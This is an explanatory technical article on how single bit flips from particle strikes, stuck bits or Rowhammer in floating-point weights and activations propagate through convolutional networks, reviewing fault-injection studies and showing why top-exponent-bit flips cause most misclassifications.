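# Which parts of a convolutional network are most vulnerable to hardware faults, and how one flipped bit becomes a misclassification

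## How a convolutional network computes and how hardware corrupts it

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each thing the image might show. It passes the image through a series of layers, and nearly all the work in those layers is multiplying and adding. Cars, robots and medical imaging software use such networks. In the chips that run them, a stored 0 occasionally turns into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Most of these flips leave the network's answer unchanged, but a few change it. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) reports many cases in which flipping a single bit in a simulated chip made the network mislabel a truck, in their example as a bird. Whether a flip does harm depends a good deal on what the bit stood for, so it helps to know what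 numbers a network handles and where the chip keeps them.

### One image through a small network

LeNet, which Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs developed to read handwritten digits, is small enough to follow by hand. The *LeNet* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the size of every layer for a version with sigmoid activations and average pooling. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) ran the fault experiments in *Terminal Brain Damage* on a LeNet with the same number of parameters, 61,706, but with ReLU and max pooling. This section follows the second version because the four networks that Li and colleagues tested also use ReLU and max pooling.

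The input image is a 28-by-28 grid of brightness values. The first layer has six filters. Each filter is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, which are numbers the network learned in training. The chip lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the 25 products and one more learned number, the bias, to get one output value. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights. With a blank border two pixels wide around the image, the filter fits in 784 positions, so each filter produces a 28-by-28 grid of outputs, called a channel or feature map.

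Deeper layers do the same across several channels at once. For a single image and a filter that moves one step at a time, the formula in the tutorial *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reduces to

$$O[u][x][y] = B[u] + \sum_{k}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} I[k][x+i][y+j] \times W[u][k][i][j]$$

where $I$ is the layer's input, $W$ the weights, $B$ the biases and $O$ the output, $u$ numbers the filters, $k$ the input channels, and $i$ and $j$ the positions within a filter. In LeNet's second convolutional layer $k$ runs over six channels, so each output is a sum of 150 products.

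ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows each convolution, replacing negative numbers with zero and keeping positive ones. The results are called activations, the numbers that the network computes for this one image and passes to the next layer. Max pooling then keeps only the largest activation in each 2-by-2 block, which shrinks the grid to 14 by 14. A second round of convolution, ReLU and pooling leaves 16 channels of 5 by 5, or 400 numbers. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output has its own weight for every input. The last layer produces ten logits, one raw score per digit, and the network picks the digit with the largest logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order. An error that reaches the logits therefore changes the answer only if it overcomes the margin, which is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest.

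| Layer | Output | Parameters | Uses of each weight per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 1 to 6 channels | 6 × 28 × 28 | 156 | 784 |
| Convolution, 6 to 16 channels | 16 × 10 × 10 | 2,416 | 100 |
| Fully connected, 400 to 120 | 120 | 48,120 | 1 |
| Fully connected, 120 to 84 | 84 | 10,164 | 1 |
| Fully connected, 84 to 10 | 10 | 850 | 1 |

LeNet's two convolutional layers hold 4% of its parameters but do 86% of its 416,520 multiply-adds. A random bit flip will therefore probably land in a fully connected layer if it hits the stored weights, and in a convolutional layer if it hits the arithmetic.

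LeNet has no normalisation layer, but most later networks do. Batch normalisation, the standard kind, usually sits between the convolution and the activation function and computes

$$y = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's inputs, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are normally fixed numbers in memory like the weights, so the layer only rescales its input. Local response normalisation, an older method, scales each activation down according to the size of its neighbours while the network runs. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, uses it.

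### Where the numbers sit

Many of these networks run on accelerators, chips designed for this arithmetic. The survey *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes their usual design. Main memory (DRAM) is outside the chip, typically has a capacity of several gigabytes, and stores the weights and activations of the whole network. A global buffer on the chip holds the data currently needed and feeds it to an array of processing elements, each with a multiplier, an adder and a little storage of its own. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* gives the size of the global buffer as several hundred kilobytes and that of the registers in each processing element as a few kilobytes or less. Graphics processors (GPUs) have a similar hierarchy of main memory, caches and registers.

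Each multiply-add reads three values (a weight, an activation and the running sum) and writes one, the new sum, back to the accumulator. AlexNet needs 724 million multiply-adds per image. The same tutorial calculates that if all these reads and writes went to main memory, the chip would make nearly 3,000 million accesses per image, and that keeping copies of the data close to the arithmetic units and reusing them can reduce this to 61 million.

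Reusing data saves energy but also spreads errors. Li and colleagues distinguish faults in the latches of the arithmetic units from faults in buffers. The chip reads a latched value once, but it may read a buffered value many times before replacing it. In LeNet, a wrong product in the second convolutional layer corrupts one output. A wrong activation entering that layer can affect 400 of its 1,600 outputs, because up to 25 filter positions cover it and there are 16 filters. A wrong weight in the first layer can affect all 784 outputs of its channel.

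### What corrupts them, and for how long

A soft error is a temporary fault that changes bits but usually doesn't damage the device. The usual cause is a neutron from the atmosphere that disturbs a transistor, which either flips a bit in memory or sends a spike of current through a logic circuit (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*). The spike can cause an error only if a latch captures it.

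Engineers call such faults transient, to distinguish them from permanent faults, which are defects in the hardware itself. *ISimDL* (2023) also makes this distinction. The standard model of a permanent fault is a stuck bit, which always reads 0 or always reads 1, whatever the chip writes to it. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) list manufacturing variation, wear and harsh surroundings among the causes. A bit stuck at 1 doesn't change a value that already has a 1 in that position, so they counted how often the running program encountered a wrong value.

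Reading memory can also flip bits in nearby cells. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, and the capacitors sit in rows. If a program reads the rows on both sides of a row often enough, bits in the middle row can flip. Attackers use this effect, known as Rowhammer, to corrupt data they have no permission to write. Hong and colleagues chose it as their example of a practical attack because its flips are persistent and repeatable. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory, which reduced model accuracy by up to 80%.

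A particle strike is over at once, but the wrong bit it leaves can remain after it. In an arithmetic latch the bad bit lasts until the next operation, and in a buffer it lasts until new data replaces it. In main memory, each new image overwrites the activations, but a system that serves many requests loads its weights only once, so a flipped weight stays wrong until someone reloads the model. Reloading does not fix a stuck bit, because the hardware fault is still there.

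Faults in weights and faults in activations need separate treatment. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored weight is the same for every input, whereas the activation at a given position varies from image to image. A corrupted weight therefore enters the calculation for every image that follows, while a transient fault in an activation affects the calculation for only one. A corrupted weight doesn't always cause a wrong answer. For example, if ReLU has already set the matching activation to zero, the product is still zero unless the weight has become infinite or undefined.

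### How the bits are laid out

The effect of a flipped bit depends on the number format. These are the formats relevant to the evidence, and the fixed-point layouts are the ones Li and colleagues tested.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Integer bits | Fraction bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 1 | 8 | – | 23 |
| 16-bit float | 1 | 5 | – | 10 |
| 32-bit fixed point, wide range | 1 | – | 21 | 10 |
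| 32-bit fixed point, narrow range | 1 | – | 5 | 26 |
| 16-bit fixed point | 1 | – | 5 | 10 |
| 8-bit integer | 1 | – | 7 | – |

An ordinary 32-bit float with sign bit $s$, stored exponent $e$ and fraction $f$ has the value

$$(-1)^s \times (1+f) \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

Hong and colleagues use the example of 0.15625, or $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$. Its stored exponent is $-3 + 127 = 124$, or 01111100 in binary. If we number the bits from 0 at the right-hand end, the fraction (or mantissa) fills bits 0 to 22, the exponent fills bits 23 to 30, and the sign is bit 31. The top exponent bit is bit 30, though Hong and colleagues count from 1 and call it the 31st. Flipping it from 0 to 1 changes the number to $1.25 \times 2^{125}$. A 16-bit float works the same way with 15 in place of 127, and its top exponent bit is bit 14.

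Fixed-point numbers are integers with the binary point in an agreed place and no exponent. Negative numbers use two's complement, in which the leftmost bit has a negative value. In the 16-bit format of the table, that bit is worth −32, the next one +16, and the last 1/1024. An 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127. A quantised network stores its weights and activations as such small integers, along with a scale factor that gives the value of one unit. The products soon exceed eight bits, so the chip sums them in a wider accumulator.

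### Causing faults on purpose and sorting the results

Natural faults are too rare to wait for, so researchers use fault injection. They run the network once without a fault, run it again with a chosen value corrupted, and compare the outputs. They can corrupt a weight or an activation in the program, the result of a single machine instruction, or a storage element in a simulated circuit, or they can expose a real chip to a particle beam. Bires and colleagues note that software injection takes little compute and needs no particular chip but is less accurate, while circuit simulation captures more of the hardware but is far slower.

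Researchers can seldom test every fault. Hong and colleagues estimated that a complete search of VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days on their equipment. Most studies therefore inject a random sample of faults. Li and colleagues injected 3,000 per latch, one in each run. Because each injection starts with a flip, these experiments measure the chance that a flip causes harm. They don't measure how often flips occur, which depends on a component's exposure, meaning how many bits it holds and for how long.

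Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues sort the outcomes of a fault into classes that most of this literature shares. The error is masked if the output is unchanged. The program may also crash or hang. If it finishes normally but gives a wrong output with no warning, the outcome is silent data corruption. That corruption is tolerable (Esposito and colleagues say "safe") if the numbers in the last layer change but the predicted class or the detected objects do not, and critical if they do. The way a study injects faults limits which of these outcomes it can find. Esposito and colleagues never saw a crash when they corrupted weights in software, since a corrupted weight is still just a number to multiply by. They did see crashes when they corrupted registers through machine instructions, mostly because the program then tried to access memory it was not allowed to use.

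### Three ways to count the damage

Li and colleagues measured the chance that a flip changes the top class for one image, an outcome they call SDC-1. They compared the result with the fault-free prediction rather than the correct label, so a flip that corrected a wrong answer would count too. They also recorded looser and stricter variants, such as a new top class from outside the original top five.

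Hong and colleagues look at a whole test set. Their relative accuracy drop is

$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pristine}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pristine}}}$$

and they treat a drop above 0.1 as serious. For their LeNet, at 98.81% accuracy, that means losing about 9.9 percentage points; for their ImageNet version of AlexNet, at 56.52%, it takes only about 5.7.

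They build another measure from this, the share of vulnerable parameters. A parameter is vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits causes a drop above 0.1. The share is more relevant to attacks than to particle strikes, because an attacker may be able to choose which bit to flip. In VGG16 on ImageNet, 42.1% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable, but the same paper estimates the chance that one random flip does such damage at 1.32%, which is 42.1% divided by the 32 bits of a float. This estimate is conservative because it assumes that only the top exponent bit can do the harm.

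Without that correction, the published numbers look inconsistent. For AlexNet with 32-bit floats, Li and colleagues report a 0.38% chance that a fault changes the top class, while Hong and colleagues report that 47.34% of parameters are vulnerable, a figure about 125 times as large. Dividing the second figure by 32 lowers it to 1.48%. The remaining factor of four has no single explanation, because the studies differ in both where the faults struck and what counted as damage. Li and colleagues studied faults in arithmetic latches and counted any changed answer, while Hong and colleagues studied faults in stored weights and counted only flips that lowered accuracy by at least a tenth.

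The average chance that a flip changes the network's answer does not determine how many flips are dangerous. Suppose that a network is 90% accurate and that each of 1,000 weight flips changes the answer on 5% of the images. The average chance is 5%, and no flip reaches the 0.1 threshold. Now suppose that 50 of the flips change the answer on every image and the other 950 do nothing. The average is still 5%, but each of those 50 flips makes the network misclassify every image it had classified correctly.

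### The belief under test

For a long time, the common view was that neural networks tolerate small damage. Engineers can prune a network by deleting many of its weights, or add slight noise to the weights, and accuracy declines gradually. The literature calls this tolerance to "brain damage". Li, Hari and colleagues wrote in 2025, in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, that people had expected the same tolerance to cover soft errors. On average it largely does. In their table of results from several studies, the chance that a fault reaches the output ranges from roughly 0.1% to 1.6%.

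But pruning changes a weight by at most the weight's own size, while a flipped exponent bit can change it by far more. Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. The AlexNet that Hong and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is about the same size, and a single flip could cause a serious drop in accuracy in 47.31% of its parameters. If Qin's errors had been random flips in 32-bit floats like these, about 38 of the 2,600 should each have caused a serious drop. Both results can be right only if the kind of error, the number format or some other difference between the two networks has a very large effect.

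## What the arithmetic predicts

Much of the gap between Qin's result and that of Hong and colleagues follows from how floating-point numbers work. The number format determines how large an error each flip causes, the convolution formula determines how far that error spreads through a layer, and the margin determines whether it changes the network's answer.

### One weight, bit by bit

A weight of 0.15625, the same number as before, has the exponent bits 01111100 in a 32-bit float. From left to right, these bits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping a bit worth $v$ from 0 to 1 adds $v$ to the stored exponent, which multiplies the weight by $2^v$, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by $2^v$.

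| Bit | Flip | New value of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 (sign) | 0 to 1 | −0.15625 |
| 30 (top exponent bit) | 0 to 1 | $5.3 \times 10^{37}$ |
| 29 | 1 to 0 | $8.5 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| 28 | 1 to 0 | $3.6 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 27 | 1 to 0 | 0.0000024 |
| 26 | 1 to 0 | 0.00061 |
| 25 | 1 to 0 | 0.0098 |
| 24 | 0 to 1 | 0.625 |
| 23 (lowest exponent bit) | 0 to 1 | 0.3125 |
| 22 (top fraction bit) | 0 to 1 | 0.21875 |
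| 21 | 1 to 0 | 0.125 |
| 0 (lowest fraction bit) | 0 to 1 | 0.156250015 |

Of the 32 possible flips, 31 change this weight by less than 0.5. The other one multiplies it by $2^{128}$.

The fraction bits matter little because each is worth half as much as the one to its left. *Relative error due to a single bit-flip in floating-point arithmetic* (2013) calculates that more than half of single-bit flips in a 64-bit float change the number by less than one part in a million. A 32-bit float has fewer fraction bits, but flipping any one of the lowest 17 still changes the number by less than 1%.

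In a 16-bit float, the same weight has a stored exponent of 12, or 01100. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$ and gives 10,240. No other single flip changes the weight by more than 0.47.

### Why 0-to-1 flips are the dangerous ones

A 1-to-0 flip in the exponent shrinks a number towards zero, so, like pruning, it can't change the number by more than its own size, but a 0-to-1 flip can.

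A float's value determines which of its exponent bits are 0. Every 32-bit float with a magnitude below 2 has a stored exponent of at most 127, so its top exponent bit, bit 30, is 0. That bit is 1 in all larger floats, including 2 itself, so flipping it is the only single-bit change that can raise a magnitude from below 2 to 2 or more.

The next three exponent bits (29, 28 and 27) are all 1 when the stored exponent is between 112 and 127, which covers magnitudes from $2^{-15}$, about 0.00003, up to 2. Hong and colleagues point out that most weights lie in this range, so flipping any of these three bits can only reduce their magnitude.

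A larger number such as 3 has the stored exponent 128, or 10000000. Flipping the top exponent bit reduces 3 to almost nothing, but the other seven exponent bits are all 0, so flipping any of them makes it larger. Flipping bit 29 turns 3 into $5.5 \times 10^{19}$, bit 28 gives about 13 billion, and bit 27 gives 196,608. Activations can easily exceed 2, so an activation may have several dangerous bits, while a typical weight has one. An activation of exactly zero, which is common after ReLU, is stored as all 0s, and flipping its top exponent bit gives only 2.

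Bit position alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Bires and colleagues base their sampling method on this. For each layer and bit position, they use a regression tree to divide the stored values into ranges that respond similarly to a flip, then inject more faults into the ranges that matter most to the estimated failure rate.

Values from 1 up to 2 have a stored exponent of 127. Flipping its top bit raises it to 255, a pattern of eight 1s that the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinite because its fraction bits are all zero, while 1.5 becomes NaN. The same happens in a 16-bit float, where the stored exponent goes from 15 to 31.

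These special values spread easily. Zero times infinity is NaN, and so is the sum of NaN and anything else. If a weight becomes infinite, any output where it is multiplied by a zero activation becomes NaN. Huge finite values can also overflow to infinity. For example, multiplying $5.3 \times 10^{37}$ by an activation of 10 exceeds the largest 32-bit float, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

### How far one error spreads

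An error can enter a convolution through either factor of a product or an intermediate result. *Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance* (2013) models a bit flip in a sum of products in these three ways. If the corrupted number is off by $\epsilon$, the convolution formula gives the error in every output. Here $K$ is the filter width, and the filter moves one step at a time.

| Corrupted number | Outputs affected | Error in each output |
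|---|---|---|
| Weight $W[u][k][i][j]$ | All positions in channel $u$ | $\epsilon \times I[k][x+i][y+j]$ |
| Bias $B[u]$ | All positions in channel $u$ | $\epsilon$ |
| Activation $I[k][a][b]$ | Up to $K \times K$ positions in every channel | $\epsilon \times W[u][k][a-x][b-y]$ |
| One partial sum | One position in one channel | $\epsilon$ |

In LeNet's second convolutional layer, a wrong weight reaches 100 outputs, compared with up to 400 for a wrong activation.

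The last column of the table matters as much as the counts. A wrong weight adds a scaled copy of the input channel to the output, so it has no effect where the input is zero. After ReLU the inputs are never negative, so a hugely negative weight lowers every output it affects, and the next ReLU sets those outputs to zero. A wrong activation adds a scaled copy of each filter's weights, which have both signs, so a hugely positive activation will almost certainly raise some outputs. The sign should therefore protect roughly half of the weights and very few of the activations.

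Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, use the same spread patterns to estimate the average error across a layer's whole output. For an $H \times H$ feature map and $C$ output channels, their formulas put the typical error from a wrong weight at

$$\frac{H}{K\sqrt{C}}$$

times the typical error from a wrong activation, if the flip changes both by the same multiple of their usual size. In the first layer of VGG16, where $H$ is 224, $K$ is 3 and $C$ is 64, the ratio is about 9. In its last convolutional layer, where $H$ is 14 and $C$ is 512, it is about 0.2. A wrong weight should thus disturb an early layer more than a wrong activation does, and a late layer less. This compares one flip with another and leaves out how many weights and activations each layer has.

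### When the answer changes

An error can corrupt every logit and still leave the answer alone. Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, count a misclassification when the error makes the original class's margin zero or negative. If $z$ stands for the logits, $\Delta$ for the errors in them and $t$ for the original top class, class $k$ overtakes when

$$\Delta_k - \Delta_t > z_t - z_k$$

Only the difference between the two errors matters, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the prediction. The class that overtakes the top one may not be the runner-up, so Yayla and Kumar train their networks to keep the top class well ahead of all the others.

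The weight of 0.15625 can now be followed to the end. Suppose that it multiplies an activation of 2, and that the neuron's other inputs add up to 0.6875. The neuron's output is then $h = 2 \times 0.15625 + 0.6875 = 1$. Two logits depend on it:

$$z_A = 3.75 + 0.25h \qquad z_B = 2.25 + 0.75h$$

Without a fault, the logits are 4 and 3, so class A wins by a margin of 1. Raising $h$ by $\delta$ reduces the margin to $1 - 0.5\delta$, so class B overtakes class A only if $h$ rises by more than 2. The weight has to grow by more than 1 to cause that rise.

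Flipping bit 24 raises the weight by 0.47, the most of any flip that keeps it below 2. The logits become 4.23 and 3.70, so the network still predicts class A. Flipping the top exponent bit gives logits of about $2.7 \times 10^{37}$ and $8.0 \times 10^{37}$ in 32-bit floats, and about 5,100 and 15,400 in 16-bit floats. The network predicts class B in both formats. The 32-bit error is more than $10^{33}$ times as large, but an error's size does not affect the prediction once it has overturned the margin.

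If the 0.25 and the 0.75 were swapped, the same flip would only have increased A's lead. An error this large outweighs the rest of the sum, so the network picks whichever class gives the corrupted neuron the largest weight. That will be the same class for every image in which the corrupted weight is multiplied by a positive activation. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a network that always gives the same answer is right 10% of the time.

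If the weight had been −0.15625, the flip would have made the neuron's sum hugely negative. ReLU would then have set $h$ to zero, so the error could not have been larger than the neuron's original output. Trained weights are split roughly evenly between positive and negative, so about half of them should have a dangerous top exponent bit. This is close to the 42% to 47% of parameters that Hong and colleagues found vulnerable in the networks described earlier.

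### Calculating what a neuron can tolerate

A real network has many layers between the fault and the logits, so there is no simple formula for the threshold, which was 2 in the example. *DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) finds it by search. In the paper's worked example, a tiny two-class network, one neuron's output can rise by any amount without changing the class, but a fall of more than 5.39 changes it. For larger networks, the program adds a trial error to one neuron's output, runs the rest of the network and searches for the smallest positive and negative errors that change the class. It then flips each of the neuron's bits and checks which flips produce an error outside the tolerated range.

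This took about 9 runs of the network per neuron on average, compared with 32 for testing every bit. In a check with random flips, at least 99.9% of those the method had labelled harmless or harmful turned out as labelled, even on images not used to find the ranges. Some of the mistakes involved NaN results, which were counted as harmful. The ranges describe one wrong neuron at a time, so they don't cover a corrupted weight that disturbs a whole channel.

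*DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to weights by adding an error to an entire output channel. It saves time by rounding errors to powers of two, ignoring those below $2^{-10}$ and assuming that all those above $2^{10}$ change the answer. The last assumption can fail because, as in the two-logit example, a huge error may raise the score of the class that was already winning. Adding the same error across the channel is exact for a bias but approximate for a weight, whose error varies with the activation at each position.

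The paper also gives the error from an exponent flip as $2^{i-23}$ times the value, where $i$ is the bit position. For bit 30, this formula gives 128 times the value, but the true factor is about $2^{128}$. The mistake doesn't affect the results for activations, because that part of the program flips the actual bits.

Across six networks, the calculated chance that a flip changes the answer ranged from 1.19% for VGG-16 to 2.76% for MobileNetV2. If one of the 32 bits in every number were dangerous, and flipping it always changed the answer, the chance would be 3.1%. Activations were more vulnerable than weights, which is consistent with the argument from signs. But the individual figures are rough. For VGG-16, the method was off by an average of 0.94 percentage points when checked against injecting every possible weight fault into a sample of channels. That error is within the researchers'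 one-point target but nearly as large as the 1.19% calculated for the whole network.

### Average error

Other analyses start from a rate of faults instead of a single flip. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, consider a neuron that computes $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and suppose that every bit of every weight flips independently with probability $p$. They prove that for floating-point weights the expected squared error in the output is

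$$\mathbb{E}[(y'-y)^2] = \sum_i x_i^2\,(\Omega_i - \Gamma_i^2) + \Big(\sum_i x_i(\Gamma_i - w_i)\Big)^2$$

where $\Gamma_i$ is the average value of the corrupted weight and $\Omega_i$ the average of its square. The first part measures how widely the corrupted weights scatter, and the second how far they shift on average. An input of zero contributes nothing to either.

The exponent dominates. An exponent bit worth $v$ that holds a 0 multiplies $\Omega_i$ by

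$$(1-p) + p \times 2^{2v}$$

and for the top exponent bit of a 32-bit float $2^{2v}$ is $2^{256}$. Suppose that one bit in a billion flips. The weight of 0.15625 then has a typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, of about $1.7 \times 10^{33}$. Yet there is a 99.999997% chance that none of its bits has flipped at all. The average describes an event that almost never happens.

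Squared error also keeps growing after the answer has changed. By this measure, the top-exponent flip in the example is about $10^{67}$ times worse in a 32-bit float than in a 16-bit float, although both flips produce the same wrong class. The theorem therefore shows which bits produce the largest errors, but it can't predict accuracy without the margins.

The calculation also leaves out infinities and NaN, so for a weight of 1.5 it omits the most dangerous bit. It assumes that bits flip independently, which is a reasonable model of isolated particle strikes, but Bacellar and colleagues say their numbers should not be taken as exact for stuck cells, bursts or other faults that hit many bits together.

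Huang and colleagues bring the margin back in. They argue that after many random errors have spread through a few layers, the error in each neuron is a sum of many small contributions and so roughly follows a normal distribution. If two logits are separated by a margin $m$ and have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a wrong answer is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

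where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 1, the probability is 0.2% for $\sigma = 0.25$, 8% for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 24% for $\sigma = 1$. It never rises above 50%, the rate for guessing between two classes. With more classes there are more rivals that might overtake, so the model predicts that accuracy falls faster.

The model was tested on VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with error rates from one bit in ten million to one in ten thousand. It matched the simulations well when they ran a single image 10,000 times. It was less accurate with 10,000 different images because it doesn't account for differences between images. An S-shaped curve fitted to four measured points did better, though it doesn't explain the results.

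A normal distribution describes the errors from one large flip poorly. In the two-logit example, the errors are far from independent, since both come from the same neuron and the error in B is always three times the error in A. Huang and colleagues found a similar limit in LeNet. After a flip in an input to the second convolutional layer, the errors in later layers fitted a normal curve, but the errors in that layer did not. Their formulas for the size of a flip also apply to 8-bit and 16-bit integers, in which no flip can exceed the range of the format.

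The two models reach different conclusions about depth because they measure different things. Bacellar and colleagues add new faults at every layer and calculate that errors build up from layer to layer. Huang and colleagues conclude that depth has no direct effect. They divide the error by the usual spread of the activations, and a typical layer scales both by about the same factor, so one error keeps roughly the same relative size as it travels. At a fixed fault rate, however, a deeper network usually has more bits and so collects more errors, which is consistent with the formula Huang and colleagues use to combine errors from several layers.

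### Worst-case guarantees

A guarantee has to hold for every image and every fault. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) distinguish neurons that crash and output zero from neurons that output arbitrary values. They prove that the number of crashes a network with a single layer of neurons can tolerate is the largest acceptable output error divided by the largest output weight. If the output may be off by 0.1 and no weight exceeds 0.02, any five neurons can crash.

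For arbitrary values the result is much harsher. If there is no limit on what a neuron can send, no network can tolerate even one such neuron, because a large enough value will overwhelm all the others. A top-exponent flip comes close to this case. To get a useful bound, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assume that no faulty neuron can send a value larger than some capacity $C$. For one faulty neuron in layer $l$ of $L$, the output error is then at most

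$$C \times K_\varphi^{\,L-l} \times w^{(L+1)} \times \prod_{l'=l+1}^{L} N_{l'}\, w^{(l')}$$

where $K_\varphi$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, $N_{l'}$ the number of neurons in a layer and $w^{(l')}$ the largest weight leading into it. A similar bound covers faulty weights.

The proof requires a bounded activation function such as the sigmoid, which rules out ordinary ReLU. In 32-bit floats $C$ would be about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so the guarantee would be useless without some other limit on the values. The guarantee is also very conservative, because it assumes that all the errors add up through the largest weights. For a layer with 120 inputs, whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.09 and a maximum size of 0.27, the worst-case calculation multiplies an error by about 32. If the errors and weights have random signs, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical factor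 is about 1.

Later work moved towards averages. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) bound the expected error when neurons crash, but acknowledge that the bound can look too pessimistic in the average case. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) obtain a probabilistic guarantee for small numbers of random crashes. A crash removes only the neuron's contribution, as pruning does, so these results help explain why networks degrade gradually when neurons crash, but they don't apply to faults that multiply a value by $2^{128}$.

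### Predictions to test

The arithmetic makes several predictions that fault injection can check:

- In weights of magnitude below 2, nearly all harmful flips should be 0-to-1 flips of the top exponent bit. If fraction bits often did harm, margins would have to be far narrower than in the example.
- A random flip in a 32-bit weight should change the answer about 3% of the time at most, and about half as often where ReLU cancels the negative weights.
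- Activations of 2 or more should be vulnerable in several of the lower exponent bits. Activations of zero should be fairly safe.
- A large error in one weight should push most images into the same class.
- A wide margin should protect against small errors and give almost no protection against a top-exponent flip.

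## Which bits and values matter when flips are injected in software

The simplest way to test these predictions is to flip bits inside a program. Weights are easier to test than activations because they are the same for every image.

### Flipping the weights

Hong and colleagues flipped bits in the parameters of 19 networks. Eight of these classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In these eight, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured accuracy on all 10,000 test images after each flip. Testing the larger networks this way would have taken too long, so they flipped fewer bits, used a tenth of the images and, for ImageNet, tested only a sample of the parameters.

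| Images | Networks | Bits flipped | Parameters tested | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | All 32 | All | 45–51%, and 99% in one network |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 8 exponent bits | All | 41–47% |
| ImageNet | 5 | Top exponent bit | 20,000, drawn five times | 41–49% |

At the 0.1 threshold, the share of vulnerable parameters was similar in nearly every network. Doubling the width of every layer in the basic MNIST network changed the share only from 50.2% to 50.0%, so the number of vulnerable parameters grew in proportion to the network's size. InceptionV3 had one of the lowest shares, 40.8%, partly because its file includes branches used only during training. Excluding those branches' weights raised the share to 46.5%. The network with 99% vulnerable parameters uses an activation function that lets negative values through, so its negative weights don't have the protection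 that ReLU provides.

The researchers counted 1,562,364 harmful flips in the sign and exponent bits of five of the networks, and every one went from 0 to 1. The count excludes the fraction bits, but the complete tests on MNIST showed that flips there rarely did serious damage.

Almost every vulnerable parameter had exactly one harmful bit. LeNet had 28,879 vulnerable parameters and 28,902 harmful flips, so at most 23 parameters had a second harmful bit. In the CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet, the two counts were 1,185,957 and 1,185,964. One entry in the direction count seems to have the wrong label. It lists 314,768 harmful flips for the basic CIFAR-10 network, which is too few because that network had 363,630 vulnerable parameters, each with at least one harmful flip. The number fits a version of that network trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons), which had 314,745 vulnerable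 parameters.

These results match the arithmetic closely, but the evidence is better for small networks than for large ones. In the ImageNet networks, Hong and colleagues flipped only the top exponent bit, based on their MNIST results. Their ImageNet shares are therefore minimum values, and they don't show whether flipping other bits also does harm in networks that large.

Many of the flips did damage far above the threshold. In LeNet, about 40% of the parameters could cut the relative accuracy by more than half. In ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, the vulnerable share stayed near 50% even when the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.8. One would expect this if a huge error made the network assign every image to the same class, which would be right for only 0.1% of images when there are 1,000 classes. Accuracy alone can't confirm this explanation, because random guessing would score equally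 badly.

The damage from a flip also seems to depend more on the stored number than on the network's task. Engineers often build a new network by copying the early layers of a public one, leaving them unchanged and training only the final layers. Hong and colleagues built a traffic-sign network and a flower network this way, then corrupted 1,000 parameters in each layer. Every vulnerable parameter in the copied layers was vulnerable in both the original network and the new one.

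### Why "half the parameters" means about one flip in seventy

LeNet has 61,706 parameters of 32 bits each, so there are 1,974,592 ways to flip one bit. Of these flips, 28,902 (1.46%) are harmful. The harmful bits are spread across 46.8% of the parameters, and nearly all of these vulnerable parameters have only one.

The estimate of about 1.3% for VGG16 is based on the assumption that only the top exponent bit does harm. LeNet requires no such assumption, because Hong and colleagues tested the other bits too. In the network with 99% vulnerable parameters, 21,711 flips were harmful. They make up 3.1% of all possible flips, which is almost exactly the predicted ceiling of one bit in 32. The share in ordinary ReLU networks is about half of that, also as predicted.

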